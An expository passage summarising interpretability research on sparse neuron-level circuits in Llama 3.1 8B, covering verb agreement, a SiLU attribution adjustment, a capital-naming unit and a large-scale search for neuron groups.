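Even readable units are of limited use if explaining one behaviour takes thousands of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They ranked the MLP units by importance, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed the others at their mean activations. About 200 units reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. SAE features gave circuits of similar size, but an SAE also leaves a reconstruction error that its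 features do not explain.

Arora and colleagues' ranking method avoids a problem with SiLU's gradient. At z = −1.28, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is zero, so multiplying z by the slope gives an estimated contribution of zero. Their method instead holds σ(z) fixed at 0.22 when calculating the slope, so the estimate is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the function's full output.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important units for this question and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. One unit appeared to help the model name a capital. Changing its activation alone made the model name the state instead in most of 50 similar questions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many units for a person to interpret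 easily.

These behaviours may be unusually simple, because the researchers chose them in advance. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes a broader search of the same base model. The researchers used ten million prompts to find groups of units that were often important together, then tested the groups on new prompts. A group counted as an explanation if removing it changed the prediction substantially, but removing almost all the other MLP units in the same layers and keeping the group did not.

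Groups of at most 128 units explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained the contributions of at least twelve layers for 3.3% of prompts. The remaining prompts may depend on small groups that the search missed, because it examined only the last token of each prompt and assigned each unit to only one group per run.
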